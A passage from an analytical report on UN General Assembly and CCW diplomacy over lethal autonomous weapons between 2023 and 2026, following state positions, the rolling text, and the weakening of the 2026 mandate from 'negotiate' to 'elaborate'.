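The committee votes and sponsors come from three campaign reports. According to the first, Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), the 2023 resolution put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others. It did not call for negotiations.

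States could therefore vote in favour without endorsing a treaty. The United States, which had resisted negotiations for years, voted in favour in December 2023, according to the United Nations record of the Assembly's vote. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. The United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) notes that Russia had objected in the First Committee that the text sought to undermine the work of the CCW. Brazil, Chile and Mexico voted in favour in both 2023 and 2024.

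The 2024 resolution provided for two days of consultations in New York, open to every UN member. Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few highly militarised states had forced the sponsors to narrow the resolution. According to the United Nations record, India moved from opposition to abstention, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine moved from support to abstention. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the other five are close to that war, which may have made all six warier of limits on their own weapons.

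Ninety-six states attended the consultations in May 2025. That autumn's resolution encouraged "further exchanges" but did not schedule another round. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), it called on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", "with a view to future negotiation". The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, and the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records the vote. The First Committee would vote on the subject again in October 2026. Until then, the Assembly had used its freedom from the consensus rule mainly to press the CCW to finish its work.

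That pressure may have had some effect. In November 2023, soon after the first committee vote, the CCW's parties instructed the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument and report to the Review Conference in 2026. This was more than they had agreed to in 2021, though still not a mandate to negotiate.

### The argument over leaving

Those who wanted to move the talks outside the CCW had a precedent in cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. At the CCW's Review Conference of November 2006, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, but failed to get consensus. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

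Writing about autonomous weapons in Just Security, Docherty and Wareham argued that like-minded states that decide by vote can negotiate and adopt a strong treaty in fifteen months or less. They suggested either an independent process, like those that led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties, or one that starts in the General Assembly, as the treaty banning nuclear weapons did. Fiji repeated their argument to the Secretary-General in 2024 in nearly the same words, calling for a forum that could "aim higher, move faster" and include more countries.

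Defenders of the CCW value it because the military powers belong to it. The Netherlands, which wanted a binding ban on some autonomous weapons, preferred a CCW protocol for this reason. China warned that starting again elsewhere could widen differences and reverse the progress of the past decade. The cluster munitions treaty was negotiated outside the CCW, and China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States never joined it. Russia has used cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. The same five states are on Docherty and Wareham's list of countries investing heavily in autonomous weapons, so a treaty without them would cover few of the most important ones.

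Staying in the CCW would not necessarily bind the military powers either, since Russia could help write a protocol and then decline to join it. The CCW does give them influence over the text, including the power to block it, and that influence might produce rules they could accept. China told the Secretary-General that it would consider a legal ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, modelled on the blinding lasers protocol, but it defined those weapons so narrowly that the ban might cover very little.

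Supporters of a separate treaty can also reply that a ban puts pressure on states that stay outside. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. This pressure would probably be weaker for autonomous weapons. Anyone can photograph unexploded bomblets on the ground, but the wreck of a drone rarely shows whether a person or a program selected the target, so a government could plausibly deny using an autonomous weapon and would be hard to shame.

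The comparison with the cluster munitions treaty has another weakness. That treaty had practical effects partly because Britain, France and Germany joined and destroyed large stockpiles. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would need members with comparable arsenals, and the Dutch position suggests that even sympathetic European governments would be reluctant to leave the CCW. But waiting for them also has a drawback if the GGE never receives a mandate to negotiate. A separate treaty is therefore easier to justify as a last resort, after the CCW has missed a definite deadline.

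Mexico was the most open of the three states to another forum, though it did not ask for an immediate break with the CCW. It had proposed the 2006 mandate, joined the treaty that followed, and sponsored all three resolutions on autonomous weapons. In its reply to the Secretary-General, it said it hoped the Assembly would guide the international approach and serve as a "catalyst" for negotiating and adopting new rules.

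Chile also belongs to the cluster munitions treaty, but on autonomous weapons it concentrated on the CCW talks in Geneva and sponsored none of the three resolutions. By May 2024 it had joined the group of states behind a draft sixth protocol to the CCW, which had grown from 13 to 16 members. The group urged the CCW's parties to act in the GGE and called for treaty negotiations as soon as possible, without insisting on a venue.

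Brazil, which has manufactured cluster munitions, never joined the 2008 treaty banning them. In 2020 it asked for a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons. Its ambassador was chairing the GGE when the General Assembly took up its first resolution on the subject, which Brazil supported but did not sponsor. Brazil did sponsor the 2024 resolution, which described the New York consultations as complementary to the GGE's work. It seems to have accepted the General Assembly as a way to push the CCW forward, but there is little sign that it wanted the Assembly to replace the CCW.

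## The 2026 mandate proposal and the Seventh Review Conference

In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, "without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore draft provisions that looked like treaty articles, without deciding whether they would become a treaty. It had ten days of meetings a year and had to report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The parties also asked it to finish sooner if it could, preferably before the end of 2025 (CCW, 2025).

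### The rolling text and the 42 states

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group. At its second session of 2024 he introduced a draft that combined proposals from many states, and delegates called it the "rolling text" because he kept revising it. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the broadest definition that delegations suggested in 2018. The document opens with a warning that no part had consensus until the whole text did, so any state could reopen any paragraph until the last day.

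Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland drafted a statement in support of the rolling text, and Brazil read the statement out at the GGE's September 2025 session. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) has the backing of 39 parties, including Chile and Mexico, and three observer states. The 42 states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW.

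France and Germany were in the group, although in 2018 they had proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty. Joining was easy for them because the 42 asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying it should be binding. In a separate paper that November, Brazil (2025) restated its own goal of a legally binding instrument. The 42 also endorsed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", where the 2018 mandate proposal had "meaningful human control". Brazil had argued in 2020 for "control" and against "judgment", so it presumably accepted both words to gain a larger coalition.

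Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined the statement in November 2025, when Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it to the annual meeting of the parties. That paper lists 42 parties and two observers. Stop Killer Robots counted 46 states, apparently by adding the four newcomers to the earlier 42 without subtracting Malawi and Samoa, which are missing from the new list. Procedural disputes prevented substantive debate at the meeting for the third year in a row, so the parties could not discuss the matter. By 4 September 2026 support had grown to more than 70 states, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the research team of Stop Killer Robots.

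### The last day of the expert talks

That Friday was also the GGE's last day. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that diplomats were unsure there would be any agreement. The group adopted a report by consensus that day, but only after large cuts.

The Washington Post later reconstructed the cuts from documents and three people who knew about the talks. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised its findings for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. American and Russian diplomats had pushed through the deletion of requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and of a reference to ethical considerations. They also removed the requirement that people review targets identified by an AI system before an attack, the cut that IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) put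 first. They did this in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and campaigners absent. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

Delegates' statements a week later, at the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, support much of this account. According to the machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in "all the previous versions" and were now gone. Brazil also found the prohibitions weaker; the report no longer recognised that existing law forbids weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Mexico regretted the lack of firmer provisions on accountability, human control and the prevention of bias. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes but did not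 name them.

Some of the lost material, notably on reliability and predictability, had been central to the draft treaty elements that Chile and Mexico wrote in 2022. France was much happier with the report, but said the subjects still missing from it included legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

The surviving elements include a characterization of the weapons, a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement of "control and human judgment", and measures on risk and accountability. In den Bosch said the risk measures rest on a requirement that the use and expected effects of a weapon can be understood. That requirement keeps some of the idea of predictability without using the word. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and judgment as "critical advances in our collective thinking".

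The American objections are a little puzzling because, as 谭 notes, the Pentagon's own 2023 directive has several provisions similar to the deleted ones. But in June 2026 President Trump had ordered a revision of that directive within 90 days, and the government had not published the new version by late September. The delegation may have wanted to avoid wording that the government was about to drop, though this is conjecture.

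### Competing mandates

The GGE recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that merely extending the discussions was "not an acceptable outcome" and that it wanted a binding protocol. Brazil still thought the CCW offered the best path but said the goal could not be "indefinitely postponed". Mexico also asked for negotiations. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days at most if the parties only renewed the old mandate. It also wanted to explore the majority route in Article 8 of the convention.

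Russia wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and held that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States asked for several more years of discussion, with more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India also preferred to continue deliberating. Singapore, which sympathised with the goal of binding rules, warned that a premature treaty without the states that develop the weapons would hardly be effective. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to one that combined legal and political commitments, an idea that came up again on the last night of the Review Conference.

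In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed a mandate to negotiate a sixth protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the proposal in a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. An expert group open to all parties would meet for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven countries did not specify any prohibitions. They proposed to build on the weak September elements, so negotiators would have had to restore anything that the United States and Russia had removed. The advantage was that all governments had just agreed to those elements, so none could call them unfamiliar.

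Chile was not among the seven, and Løvold gives no reason. Chile probably had not turned against a protocol, since it had joined the 2025 statement and, before that, the group of states behind a draft sixth protocol.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the Review Conference's committee on the subject, released his own draft on 23 October. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that it provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. Schialer kept the protocol and gave negotiators another year and five more days in total. The United States instead proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's report on the conference.

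| Mandate | Task | Legal status of the result | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2023 | Consider and formulate elements of an instrument | Left open | 10 days a year; report in 2026 |
| Seven states, October 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | 25 days; draft in 2027 |
| Schialer, October 2026 | Negotiate a protocol | Binding | 15 days a year; draft by 2028 |
| United States | Work towards an agreement | Non-binding | Five years |
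| Adopted on 21 November 2026 | Elaborate an instrument | Left open | Two years, until 2028 |

### How many states wanted negotiations

On 22 October, 50 states, including Brazil, Mexico, France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. The figure comes from Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Britain did not sign. The ICRC counted more than 70 states in favour of starting negotiations on a legal instrument.

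A week later, on 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee approved another resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. It urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States had voted for the Assembly's first, milder resolution in 2023.

During the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots published a lower number in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 163 are UN members, some of which do not belong to the CCW, that voted for negotiations on an instrument that might not be binding. The 98 supported a binding one, which is closer to what Brazil and Mexico were asking for. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its 128 members, but the conference decided by consensus rather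 than by majority vote.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda in a separate dispute. This threw the week into disarray, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the fullest account of what followed. A clear majority at first supported a binding protocol by 2028, as Schialer had proposed, and a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. Pakistan said on Tuesday that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility.

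By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that is still in dispute. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate", the verbs used in 2023, as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". They also disagreed about what the resulting agreement would do. Under one heavily qualified sentence, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". That wording would have moved the proposal towards the American and Russian view that existing law is enough.

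On Friday afternoon, in a closed meeting, a new draft mentioned negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what the term meant, because the CCW is itself a framework. According to delegates in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Treaty supporters then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol". The next version dropped the presumption. At around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate"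 and the other phrase had been removed.

The all-night session ended just before 5 a.m., according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The parties had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that they left the experts to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

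Most accounts hold Russia responsible, including the Guardian's and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, said only that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate". The Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) names the United States among the opponents of a mandate for a binding treaty.

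The order of the drafts helps show who was responsible for each change. By two o'clock the text no longer guaranteed a treaty, because treaty supporters had already given up the protocol in the hope of satisfying both powers. Russia's last objection turned a negotiation with an uncertain legal outcome into a process that no government had to call a negotiation. It also removed the only description of what the instrument should contain. If Russia had given way at that point, Brazil and Mexico would have had a negotiation but still no guarantee of a binding protocol.

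### Two readings of the result

Thöni told reporters that the parties had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument". In The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), he adds that the work ahead should settle which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The mandate permits this two-tier approach but does not require it, because it no longer refers to prohibitions and restrictions. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but also said the glass was half full or half empty and recalled that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal that year.

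Campaigners were mostly critical of the mandate. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing" because the technology was "racing ahead". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The result also fell short of what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for. The ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, to act now to preserve meaningful human control, and its president had joined Guterres in calling for a binding treaty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was milder, saying in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

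A comparison with the earlier mandates gives some support to the official view. The parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, but only for "possible measures". In 2023 the GGE was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument itself. A government that wants only an exchange of views will find it harder to argue that the group has no text to write.

The campaigners are right, however, that the group could meet the new mandate with a voluntary code of conduct. For treaty supporters to get a protocol, the experts would have to recommend a binding instrument, and the parties would then have to adopt it. Russia or the United States could block either step.
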